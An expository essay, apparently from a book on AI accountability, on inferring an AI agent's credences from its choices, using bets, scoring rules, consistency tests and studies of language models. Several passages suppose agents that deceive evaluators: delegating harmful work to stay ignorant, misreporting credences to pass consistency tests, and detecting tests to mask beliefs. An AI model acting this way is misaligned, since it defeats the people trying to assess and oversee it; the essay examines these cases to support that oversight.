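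An agent that would delete the files anyway may deserve as much blame as one that knows they are there. But it does not know this, since it gives the files a 20 per cent chance of being somewhere else. Its state of mind is better described as recklessness, and a court can consider its willingness to destroy the files when deciding how serious the recklessness was.

### Credences kept below the line

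A developer can keep an agent ignorant without the agent doing anything to avoid the truth. Suppose an evaluator says an agent knowingly deleted needed files only if its credence that the folder contained them was at least 0.99. One developer removes the agent's ability to list folders, so its credence stays at 0.8 because 80% of old folders contain files someone needs. Another trains an agent never to form a credence above 0.9, even when its evidence supports 0.997. A calibration check would expose the cap, as it would any trained underconfidence, but the first agent would pass because it is perfectly calibrated at 0.8.

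The obvious remedy is to use the credence the agent would have had without the interference. This works reasonably well for the agent with the cap, because an evaluator can work out what its evidence supported. For the agent that can't list folders, the answer depends on what the missing check would have shown. If the job did delete someone's files, they must have been in the folder, and a listing would have raised the agent's credence almost to 1. The agent would therefore count as knowing whenever harm occurred and an easy check could have revealed it, even if its credence in the harm was only 0.02 and it was negligent at most.

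The law already uses hypothetical awareness in one setting. As Simons explains, the Code treats people who are unaware of a risk because they are drunk as if they had been aware of it, but this establishes only recklessness, not knowledge. An evaluator could similarly record the credence an agent would have had as a separate finding, without using it to establish knowledge.

The developer is also a better target than the agent in these cases, because the developer who removed the listing tool acted deliberately to avoid the truth, while the agent did not choose its training and so took no such action. The developer may count as knowing even without a hypothetical credence. If each job has an independent 0.8 chance of deleting needed files, the probability that at least one of three jobs will do so is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. A developer who understands this and sends the agent to clean three folders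 is practically certain that someone will lose files.

Some agents can deliberately avoid learning what their actions cause, particularly if they can delegate work. Mukherjee and Chang imagine an AI system that launches other agents to collect material for a report, and those agents infringe copyright on a large scale to get it. A clean-up agent that has seen the colleague's files could give the job to a helper without mentioning the files. The helper might have a credence of only 0.3 that the files would be deleted, but the first agent's credence was 0.997 when it delegated the job, so it knew they would be. If the first agent had only suspected that the files were there, and had told the helper not to report what it found, it would have avoided finding out as deliberately as Pentalpha did.

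## How choices can reveal a credence

An investigator who doubts an agent's account of its own beliefs can look at its choices instead. In a 1926 essay, the philosopher Frank Ramsey explained how to find the odds at which an agent is indifferent between taking and declining a bet, and calculate its credence from them.

Suppose an agent can stake s points on a claim H. It wins w points if H is true and loses the stake if H is false. If the agent wants only points, and every point is worth the same to it, the bet has an expected value of 0, and the agent is indifferent to it, when

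Cr(H) = s / (w + s)

An agent that is only just willing to risk 99 points to win 1 has a credence of 0.99. The investigator can bound the credence without finding the exact point of indifference. If the agent will risk 49 points to win 1 but won't risk 199, its credence is between 0.98 and 0.995.

The method also works for choices that don't look like bets. In an example from *Math for AI safety* (2026), an agent picks one of two treatments for a patient, and a hidden variable determines which one works. The agent switches treatments at the point where their expected values are equal. Anyone who knows how the agent scores a cure can set these values equal and solve for its estimates of the treatments' effects.

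### A choice that depends on the files

An agent that places no value on the colleague's files will run the clean-up job whatever its credence that the job will delete them, so an investigator can't infer the credence from that choice. The investigator needs to see the agent make another choice whose payoff depends on whether the files are deleted.

Suppose the agent has scheduled the job and can no longer affect it. The investigator now lets it book a technician to restore the files the next day. The agent loses 99 points if it books and the files survive, and 1 point if it doesn't book and the job deletes them. With a credence of 0.93 in deletion, it expects to lose 0.07 × 99 = 6.93 points by booking and 0.93 points by not booking, so it doesn't book. With a credence of 0.997, it expects to lose about 0.3 points by booking and 0.997 by not booking, so it books.

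Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give the general formula for the decision threshold, which is the credence at which an agent should switch from one action to the other:

threshold = cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

They present each decision in eight ways, including as insurance and as a bet, without changing the threshold. An investigator can also keep the description the same and vary the costs to narrow the range that contains the agent's credence.

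| Cost of a needless booking | Cost of a missing booking | Threshold | Agent with credence 0.93 | Agent with credence 0.997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.90 | books | books |
| 19 | 1 | 0.95 | does not book | books |
| 99 | 1 | 0.99 | does not book | books |
| 499 | 1 | 0.998 | does not book | does not book |

Neither agent has to care about the files. It only has to care about points.

The timing of the offer matters because an agent that has booked the technician loses points if the files survive. If it still controlled the job, it would have a reason to make sure the files were deleted, so an offer meant to measure its belief about the harm could cause that harm.

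The offer may also change the belief. An agent that had never thought about the folder might infer from the offer of a technician that somebody needs its contents. In *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013) argue that an agent's betting odds therefore can't simply be equated with its credence. A rational agent bets according to the credence it has after considering the offer and the effects of betting. This matches its original credence if the bet isn't expected to affect the event and the offer is no evidence about it. An investigator could get closer to these conditions by offering a technician after every job, including jobs that obviously delete nothing, so that the offer gives the agent no new information.

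### Confusing values with beliefs

Suppose an agent would gain 10 points by running the clean-up job and refuses to run it. It may be 93 per cent sure of losing files it values at 12 points, or only 9.3 per cent sure of losing files it values at 120. Either way, the expected loss is 11.16 points. An investigator who doesn't know how much the agent values the files can't work out its credence from the refusal.

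The booking choice avoids this problem by using points instead of files, but only if a point is worth the same to the agent whether or not the files survive. Suppose points can be used to offset complaints, and the colleague will complain if the files are gone. A point might then be worth 11 times as much to the agent if the job deletes them. The odds at which it bets are its real odds multiplied by that ratio:

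betting odds = Cr(H) / (1 − Cr(H)) × (value of a point if H is true / value of a point if H is false)

With a credence of 0.9, the agent has real odds of 9 to 1 but bets at 99 to 1, as an agent with a credence of 0.99 would if points had a constant value. Further bets on the same folder won't distinguish the two agents, because the bets depend only on credence multiplied by value.

One solution is for the investigator to set up a test folder in which a fair coin decides whether the job deletes the files, and to tell the agent so. If the agent bets on deletion at 11 to 1 when it knows the chance is even, a point must be worth 11 times as much to it after a deletion. Dividing 99 by 11 then gives its real odds for the original folder, 9 to 1. This works only if the agent believes what it is told about the coin and cares about the test files as much as the real ones.

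A more basic doubt about language models is whether points affect their choices at all. If a prompt includes a 99-point penalty for a needless booking, the model may ignore the penalty or misapply it. Yamin and colleagues tested six small models (2 to 12 billion parameters) on decisions where the prompt gave both penalties. Before training, the models often chose actions that didn't follow from their own stated probabilities. They also changed those probabilities when the payoffs were added, although the evidence was the same. If such a model refuses to book at 99 to 1, that is weak evidence that its credence is below 0.99.

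### Scoring a stated probability

An investigator can also ask for a number and reward the agent for accuracy. A *scoring rule* sets a penalty based on the stated probability q and on what happens. The *Brier score* is (q − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *log score* is −ln(q) if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, measured in units called nats. Both rules are *proper*, which means that an agent minimises its expected penalty by stating its real credence. For the Brier score, an agent with credence p that states q expects a penalty of

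p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The agent can't change the p(1 − p) part. The other part is 0 only if q equals p, so any exaggeration or understatement adds to the penalty.

Scoring is quicker than a series of bets because a single answer gives a precise number. But it relies on the same assumptions about value. The agent must want a low penalty, and a point of penalty must be equally bad whether or not the files survive. An agent that minds being judged a knowing wrongdoer more than it minds a poor score has good reason to state 0.98 when the knowledge threshold is 0.99. If its real credence were 0.99, the understatement would add only 0.0001 to its expected Brier penalty.

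### Comparing what models state with what they do

In an earlier paper, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a method that requires no assumption about what a model values. They ask the model for a probability in one context and for a decision in a fresh one, so that stating the number can't influence the decision. They then test whether any roughly rational agent that believed the stated number could have made the model's decisions.

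Their definition of "roughly rational" is generous. The agent chooses each action a with some probability λ(a), and picks these probabilities to make the following as large as possible:

Σ λ(a) × (expected value of a) − C(λ)

C is a convex cost, so the agent need not always take the best action. Depending on C, the formula can describe an agent that makes random mistakes, avoids uncertainty, or prefers to stay close to a default policy, as many language models are trained to do. The main restriction is that the value of an action may depend on the true state of the world but not on the particular evidence. Otherwise, we could explain any behaviour by saying that the agent happened to like that action in that case.

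The *sufficiency* test is based on the idea that a stated credence should include everything the agent knows about the outcome that affects its decision. Once we know the stated credence, the agent's action should tell us nothing more about what will happen:

P(action | stated credence, outcome) = P(action | stated credence)

For example, suppose the clean-up agent states a credence of 0.9 for each of 1,000 folders, and the job deletes needed files in 900 of them. The agent is perfectly calibrated. But it booked a technician for 800 of the folders, of which 776 (97 per cent) lost needed files, and didn't book one for the other 200, of which 124 (62 per cent) did. The agent was evidently using information that its stated credence left out.

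An agent that states random numbers and acts at random satisfies sufficiency, because its actions carry no information about anything. The test therefore also requires *monotonicity*, which roughly means that the agent's choices move in a consistent direction as its stated credence rises. If the agent can only book or not book, it must book at least as often when it states 0.95 as when it states 0.9. With more actions, let d(a) be the value of action a if the event happens minus its value if it doesn't. The average d of the actions the agent takes must never fall as its stated credence rises. The researchers don't need to know the values of d, because they search for any set of values that satisfies the condition.

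Yamin and colleagues proved that such data can show nothing beyond the results of these two tests. If a model's answers fail either test, no agent of the kind they describe could have both believed the stated numbers and taken those actions. If the answers pass both, such an agent exists and would have produced exactly the same pattern of stated credences, actions and outcomes. This agent believes each stated number and takes each action as often as the model did when it stated that number. Monotonicity guarantees that some set of values makes these frequencies rational, and sufficiency guarantees that the agent's actions relate to the outcomes in the same way as the model's did. To learn more, an investigator has to make assumptions about what the model values, or look inside it.

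The researchers applied the tests to GPT-5 at its highest and lowest reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The four diagnostic tasks covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The heart and diabetes cases came from real patient data, and the fever and colic cases came from probability models built by a paediatrics expert. Each task had 200 cases, repeated five times. In each case, a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

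All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, even after the researchers corrected the stated probabilities for miscalibration. To measure how much information the stated probabilities lacked, the researchers trained a program to predict the diagnosis from the stated probability, and then gave it the model's action as well. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the program's squared error on average, along with the results for monotonicity.

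| Model | Error reduction from adding the action | Tasks with strict monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, highest reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, lowest reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The gaps are fairly small for the stronger models, and the average gap for DeepSeek and for the lowest GPT-5 setting is statistically compatible with zero. The gaps also vary by task. Adding the action reduced the error by 16 per cent on average for heart disease but only 2 per cent for fever.

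Choices were strictly monotonic in 9 of the 16 combinations. In another 6, they showed no clear trend in the right direction, but the results were compatible with choices that never reversed. Only Llama on the fever cases clearly violated monotonicity.

An honest agent that reports a stable credence with slight random error will fail the sufficiency test, because its action depends on the credence and not on the error. The models' answers typically varied by about 0.1 when the researchers repeated a question, so their failures of sufficiency should not be read as evidence that they were hiding something. Averaging over several answers would reduce this problem. So would treating each answer as a noisy measurement of one underlying credence, as *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) does.

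Passing both tests also doesn't show that an agent is honest. Suppose an agent always divides its real odds by 10 before stating a probability. It reports a credence of 0.99 as about 0.91 and one of 0.997 as about 0.97. The stated number contains all the information in the real one and rises when the real one does, so the agent passes. But it would state 0.99 only if its real credence were about 0.999. Yamin and colleagues accept that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and pass.

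A calibration check would expose this agent if its real credences were accurate, because events to which it assigned a stated credence of 0.91 would happen 99 per cent of the time. The booking choice might also expose it, since an agent with a credence of 0.91 shouldn't book when the threshold is 0.95. But an agent that recognised the booking as a test could give up a few points by not booking, so that its choice matched its stated credence.

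### What a capable agent's policy contains

An agent may never state a probability or represent one in a form anyone can find. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an investigator can still recover probabilities from such an agent's choices if the agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals. The proof treats the agent's policy as a black box.

The method resembles Ramsey's, but the agent chooses between goals instead of bets. Suppose a test server restores the files after every run, so the agent can repeat the clean-up job, and each run has the same probability P of deleting them. The investigator gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: the job deletes the files in at most r of 100 runs, or in more than r. The agent's first move commits it to one of these.

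If P is 0.93, a competent agent commits to more than r deletions when r is 50, and to at most r when r is 98. As r increases, the agent switches from the first commitment to the second at about 93, and dividing 93 by the number of runs gives 0.93. The investigator repeats this for every action and every possible result to reconstruct the agent's whole *world model*, the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

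The theorem makes several assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The probabilities don't change over time. The agent doesn't choose at random, and its chance of achieving any goal with up to n steps is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate. The estimate P̂ then satisfies

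|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. The choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results may reveal nothing about these probabilities, since Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can act optimally without encoding them.

They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents broke the theorem's assumptions, because each failed completely at some goals. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as the goals got longer, much as the theorem predicts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or can't see the whole environment. For agents that choose at random, the failure rate must be below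 one half and the guarantee on the error is looser.

The theorem is of limited use for side effects because it applies only if the agent is competent at goals about the deletion of the files. A clean-up agent whose only aim is free space may never have learned to pursue such goals, and its behaviour on ordinary jobs does not guarantee that it could. As with the booking choice, the investigator has to make the side effect something the agent is trying to control or predict.

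The recovered model also describes the world and may not match the agent's beliefs about it. The agent succeeds because its choices fit the real probabilities, so the probabilities inferred from its success must be close to the real ones. To recover its beliefs, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent's choices would succeed if its own model were correct, rather than that they succeed in the world. The same calculation then gives the agent's own probabilities, even if they are wrong. But the investigator has to assume that the agent has such a model and acts consistently with it. Richens and colleagues also decline to draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows. A policy might encode a probability that the agent couldn't produce if asked, and on most readings of awareness that would not be enough for knowledge.

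Watching an agent reveals much less than giving it carefully chosen goals. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical system that has learned the exact effects of two treatments on its patients. They construct two world models that match everything the system has seen but disagree about new patients taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. In one model, the first treatment gives good results for 80 per cent of these patients and the second for 20 per cent. In the other model, the figures are 40 and 80 per cent, so the second treatment is better. Nobody can tell from the system's past behaviour which model guides it.

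Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can't show how harmful an agent believes its decisions to be. An investigator can still test whether the agent expected the files to be deleted, because looking in the folder settles that bet. The result is a problem when harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the agent runs the job, looking in the folder won't show whether an automatic purge would have deleted the same files.

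### Credences close to 1

Small differences in credence near 1 are large differences in odds. Credences of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to odds of 19 to 1, 99 to 1 and 999 to 1. Knowledge thresholds are likely to be in this range, where choices become harder to interpret.

To separate credences of 0.99 and 0.999, the investigator needs a choice with a threshold between them. One example is the earlier bet of 1 point to win 500 if the files survive, which an agent would take at a credence of 0.99 but not at 0.999. But the 500-point prize also gives the agent a strong reason to protect the files secretly or persuade the investigator that they survived. If it thought it had even a 1 per cent chance of doing so, it might take the bet whatever its credence.

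Smaller stakes give the agent little reason to be precise. If its credence is 0.99, stating 0.95 adds only 0.0016 to its expected Brier penalty, the same as stating 0.54 when its credence is 0.5. The log score is better suited to credences near 1, because stating 0.95 instead of 0.99 adds about 0.025 nats to the expected penalty, nearly eight times as much as stating 0.54 instead of 0.5.

Random variation can hide the difference between credences of 0.93 and 0.997, which fall on opposite sides of many proposed thresholds but are less than 0.07 apart. In the medical tests, answers typically varied by more than that when the researchers repeated a question. The variation may be smaller for near-certain events, but an evaluator would have to check. The monotonicity test also sorted stated probabilities into only five groups, so a model could treat 0.95 and 0.999 alike and still pass.

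The method of Richens and colleagues also has trouble distinguishing probabilities close to 1. If P is above about 0.993, 100 deletions in 100 runs is more likely than not, so a perfect agent makes the same choices whether P is 0.994 or 0.9999. If the true probability is 0.99 and the agent has a failure rate of 10 per cent, the theorem guarantees an error of no more than 0.001 only if the agent can handle goals with about 22,000 steps. Richens and colleagues point out that imperfect agents don't have to learn about rare events, and the files' survival is a rare event when the agent is nearly certain to delete them.

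Checking whether an agent's near-certainty is correct takes many cases. Suppose an agent says that each of many jobs is at least 99 per cent likely to delete files, and an evaluator wants to show at 95 per cent confidence that the real frequency is above 0.99. If the frequency were exactly 0.99, the chance that all n jobs delete files would be 0.99^n, which first falls below 0.05 when n is 299. The evaluator therefore needs 299 cases if every job deletes files, and 473 if one does not.

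| Frequency to be exceeded | Cases needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.997 | 998 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |

Even a good agent will often fail this test. If its jobs delete files 99.7 per cent of the time, it has about a 41 per cent chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. The cases also have to be independent, so 299 folders belonging to one colleague who moved everything last week would provide little more evidence than one.

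These 299 outcomes don't show what the agent *believed* about any particular folder, since it might have had a credence of 0.8 each time and been underconfident. To test its belief about one folder, the evaluator can restore many copies of the agent from just before the decision, offer each the same booking, and, if their choices vary, see which option they favour. About 150 copies would usually be enough to show that an agent that books 60 per cent of the time favours booking. Its credence is then above the threshold, provided that it accepts the stated costs and its mistakes are equally likely in either direction. Adding more copies provides no evidence about whether the agent was right, because they all concern the same folder, which either loses its files or doesn't.

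## What tests of language models have found

Inferring a credence from an agent's choices assumes that the agent has a single credence. A language model might state one probability, bet according to another, and act on a third when a prompt lists the penalties for mistakes. In recent experiments, the most capable models mostly behaved as if they based all their answers on a single credence, while weaker and older models often didn't. Hardly any of the experiments tested credences high enough to count as practical certainty.

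### One degree of belief, sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, a model read a short profile of a patient from an American health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about two versions of a social science experiment and predicted which would give the higher average result.

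For each case, the researchers collected 16 outputs from separate prompts. One was a numerical probability, two were multiple-choice judgments of how likely the event was, and 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Of the decision prompts, one gave no further instructions, four specified a probability at which the model should act, four described a bet, and four stated how bad acting needlessly would be relative to failing to act.

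The researchers then fitted one hidden number, z, to each case and interpreted it as the model's degree of belief. For each decision, they assumed that

log(chance of acting / chance of not acting) = α + β × log(z / (1 − z))

The constant β must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes acting more likely. Each kind of decision has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case, so any difference in how the model treats two patients must come from z.

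The researchers tested the idea on cases they had not used to fit the constants. They withheld all 13 decisions, estimated z from the three probability judgments, and used it to predict the decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the probability judgments from the decisions. They scored the predictions with a *concordance index*, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the models' outputs. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Giving each case a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions, so one number seems to be enough.

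For the best models, the fitted relationship also carried over to new situations. After fitting it to two of the domains and two ways of presenting a decision, the researchers could predict decisions in the remaining domain with the remaining presentation. An evaluator needs this kind of transfer, because the obvious way to interpret a model's choice about a harmful side effect is to learn from harmless cases how its choices relate to its beliefs.

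For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other outputs together, measured as the improvement over guessing. Guessing gives a concordance of 0.50, so if all the other outputs gave 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, for example, the share would be 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93 per cent. Weaker models' stated probabilities were much less informative about what they would do.

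The fitted degree of belief also included nearly all the information that the decisions gave about the true outcome, at least for capable models. The single stated probabilities in the medical tests by Yamin and colleagues included less of it, as one would expect if each is a noisy measurement of a steadier belief.

However, a high concordance is weak evidence that a model distinguishes between credences close to 1, such as 0.93 and 0.997. Suppose a tenth of the cases have credences above 0.9, and a predictor guesses the order of any two of these cases but orders every other pair correctly. Only about 1 per cent of all pairs fall within that tenth, so the concordance would still be about 0.995.

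### Instructed and actual thresholds

Smolin and Wilder presented the decisions in equivalent versions. For example, a bet that wins 19 points if the patient has kidney disease and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking at any credence above 1/20. An instruction to screen at 5 per cent sets the same threshold, as does counting a missed case as 19 times as bad as a needless test. Smolin and Wilder used thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 33.3 per cent, and compared them with each model's actual threshold, the value of z at which it was equally likely to act or not.

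Three models illustrate the results. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of them, came closest to the instructed thresholds and showed almost no difference between equivalent versions. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B followed the instructions less closely, and their thresholds changed with the wording. Models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision, which could be a form of risk aversion.

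An evaluator who assumes that a model acts on the threshold its instructions imply can misjudge the model's credence. Suppose a model that should screen patients at 10 per cent actually starts screening at 20 per cent. If it declines to screen a patient, the evaluator would infer a credence below 0.1, when it might be 0.18. The model's choices still depend systematically on its credence, but the evaluator has to measure its actual threshold before using a choice to estimate that credence.

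The thresholds also limit what the results can show about practical certainty. A model that declines to screen at the 5 per cent threshold must be more than 95 per cent sure that the patient does not have the disease, and none of the decisions required more certainty than that. If the models followed the instructions, one with a credence of 0.93 in the disease's absence would screen the patient at that threshold, but models with credences of 0.96 and 0.997 would make the same choices throughout the experiment.

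None of the tasks concerned a harmful side effect of the model's own action, either. Whether a patient has kidney disease, for example, doesn't depend on what the model decides. A clean-up agent, by contrast, has to predict what its own actions will do to a colleague's files, and may have a reason to understate the risk.

### Beliefs that form during reasoning

A model's belief may also depend on what it has written so far. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases from each domain. For each case, they had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning without stating a probability, then asked it for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

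A clean-up agent could show the same pattern. In some runs it might notice that a permission setting could protect the folder and state a credence of 0.93. In others it might overlook the setting and state 0.997. An evaluator who questioned many fresh copies might get an average of about 0.96, which would match neither kind of run. To find out what the agent believed when it acted, the evaluator should restore the run that did the deleting, including its reasoning, and question the agent from that point.

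When copies of a model had reasoned separately, the researchers could usually predict one copy's decisions from another's stated probabilities, though less accurately than from its own. A fresh copy's answer is therefore some evidence of what the original believed, but weaker evidence than an answer from a copy with the same reasoning.

### Betting against stated confidence

Earlier experiments give a less favourable picture. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured each model's confidence in several ways, such as asking it for a number or reading the probability it gave to "true" as its next output. They then put the model in a situation where its confidence should have guided its actions.

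In one experiment, each model had $100 to bet on real forecasting questions at the market's current odds. As a warm-up, the researchers offered odds of 25 or 75 per cent on a fair coin, and six of the seven models always bet on the right side. But on the real questions, each model bet on the side its own confidence favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet against their own confidence more often than not.

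The models mostly bet on the same sides whether the researchers told them to maximise their money or the logarithm of their money, which rewards caution. So something fairly stable guided the bets, but it wasn't the confidence the researchers had measured.

The market's odds may have changed the models' credences, as an offer to bet can. This could explain small bets, but it doesn't easily explain bets on the wrong side. If a model's credence falls from 0.8 to 0.65 when it sees a market price of 0.5, it should still bet that the event will happen. Its credence would have to fall below 0.5 for it to switch sides.

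The models may instead have bet on whichever outcome they gave the higher credence, regardless of the market price. That is a mistake when the price is higher than the model's credence. For example, a model with a credence of 0.6 in an event should bet *against* it if the market prices it at 0.7. The warm-up would not have caught this error, because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely. If so, the models had usable credences but applied the wrong betting rule, and an evaluator would need a warm-up that catches this error before drawing conclusions from their choices.

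The other two experiments are harder to explain this way. In one, a model could answer a trivia question or use a search tool that, according to the prompt, always gave the right answer. Models generally searched more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and some answered without searching when their confidence was close to zero. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models sometimes gave up answers they were confident in and defended answers they were not confident in.

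In the search tests, models skipped easy checks despite having little confidence in their answers, even though they had nothing to gain from ignorance. A similar omission by a clean-up agent would therefore be weak evidence of wilful ignorance about the files, even though it may look like deliberate avoidance.

Across the experiments, the correlation between a model's calibration and the consistency of its actions with its confidence averaged only 0.17. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model with accurate stated probabilities also acts on them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly reports that when wrong answers carried a heavy penalty, models kept answering questions they should have skipped according to their own confidence estimates, which were often useful.

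Pal and colleagues leave open whether their methods failed to measure the models' real confidence or the models had no fixed confidence to measure. Smolin and Wilder's results make it less plausible that today's stronger models lack a fixed confidence. The two studies use different standards. A model that consistently acts at the wrong threshold is predictable, so it can do well in Smolin and Wilder's test, but it fails a test that requires its actions to follow from its stated confidence.

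Most of these tasks concern facts that the model cannot affect. The closest researchers have come to testing a model's beliefs about its own actions is asking it whether it will succeed at a task. All the models tested in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* were overconfident, and several of the strongest became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Success is an aim, not a side effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that models predict the consequences of their actions as well as they predict other events.

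### Probabilities that do not add up

A model's stated probabilities can also conflict. Suppose the clean-up agent gives a probability of 0.997 when asked whether the job will delete the files, and 0.023 when asked in a separate conversation whether the files will survive. The answers add up to 1.02 instead of 1. If knowledge requires a credence of at least 0.99, the agent knows that it will delete the files by its first answer but not by its second, which puts its credence in deletion at only 0.977.

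Someone could make a guaranteed profit from this agent by selling it both bets. If a winning bet pays 1 point, the agent spends 1.02 points on the pair and collects exactly 1, whatever happens to the files. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is open to a Dutch book exactly when no single probability distribution could have produced them all.

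Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this result to measure the incoherence of 15 models. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day's return, which could fall into any of four ranges. These ranges and their combinations give 14 events, and the researchers asked about each in a separate session. They repeated this for 100 stock-date pairs and calculated the largest profit per unit staked that a trader could guarantee.

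In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 that a return would fall in each of two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The two separate probabilities add up to 0.7833, so the bet on the combined range is overpriced by about 0.033. A trader who spreads one unit equally over the three bets is certain to make a third of that, about 0.011.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. The profit also equals the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, measured by the answer that has to move furthest. If the profit is 0.199, at least one answer must differ by 0.199 or more from any single coherent set of credences. A small profit is less informative, since an agent could misstate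 all its credences and still be coherent.

Incoherence depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Adding an irrelevant remark to the prompt, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent, could increase GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about tenfold. Asking about all 14 events at once almost removed it. This model gave 95 per cent of its answers identically in all five repetitions, so random variation was not the main cause. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) likewise reports that stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation, but often broke the rules of probability when the questions came in separate ones.

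Even a model built to output probabilities can be incoherent by enough to matter here. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with a probability instead of text. In 480 pairs of questions, they asked Jev whether a label applied to a passage and whether it did not. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, which is almost the difference between 0.93 and 0.997. For Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, the average error was 0.122 when it stated its probabilities and 0.293 when the researchers used the probabilities for its first word. Jev's errors were concentrated where it was uncertain, so they may be smaller near 1. But Jev reports only two decimal places, so it can't express a credence of 0.997.

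Some of this inconsistency may come from how language models learn. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) considers a model trained on text by two equally common authors, one of whom always asserts a claim while the other always denies it. Suppose 70 per cent of the formal text comes from the author who asserts the claim, and 70 per cent of the casual text comes from the one who denies it. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after a casual one, and more data would not change that. It would be strange to call either number the model's belief about the claim, because each depends on which author would probably have written the answer.

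Coherence also requires a model to update its probabilities by *Bayes' rule*, which uses conditional probabilities to determine how far new evidence should change a credence. The clean-up agent that saw the files in the folder should have raised its credence in deletion from 0.93 to about 0.989. If it moved only to 0.95, its credences before and after would be inconsistent.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models depart from Bayes' rule under several methods of taking in evidence. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian results, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often performed better on the task than exact calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong in some way. For instance, if the clean-up agent greatly underestimated how often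 permission settings protect folders, an exact calculation based on that estimate would also be wrong, and a cruder adjustment might end up closer to the truth.

A model can therefore have two defensible credences from the same evidence, one calculated from its stated assumptions and one it reaches directly. A court or evaluator interested in what the agent expected should prefer the credence that guided its action, even if the other follows the rules of probability more closely. An agent can sincerely hold credences that aren't perfectly consistent, as people do.

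### Training for coherence

Developers can train models to act more consistently with the probabilities they state. In their later paper, Yamin and colleagues trained six small models on examples that paired the model's own average stated probability with the action that minimised expected loss at that probability. They didn't tell the models which events had happened, so the training rewarded consistency rather than accuracy.

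Before training, when the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it stated in the same answer. Training reduced these contradictions for every model. When the models also learned to write out the calculation, the three best contradicted themselves in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions that took a familiar form, but they had more trouble with new forms. Models trained to answer directly still contradicted themselves in 16 to 43 per cent of decisions when training had left out a whole class of forms, such as bets and trades.

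Training also made the stated probabilities steadier. Before training, mentioning the payoffs shifted the models' probabilities by about 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain. After training to answer directly, the shift was between 0.02 and 0.12, and it was larger on unfamiliar subjects. Even in the improved models, mentioning the stakes could move a probability by as much as the gap between 0.93 and 0.997.

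None of the training decisions required a credence above 0.909. A model should therefore make the same choices at a credence of 0.93 as at 0.997, so the training gave the models no practice in acting on the difference.

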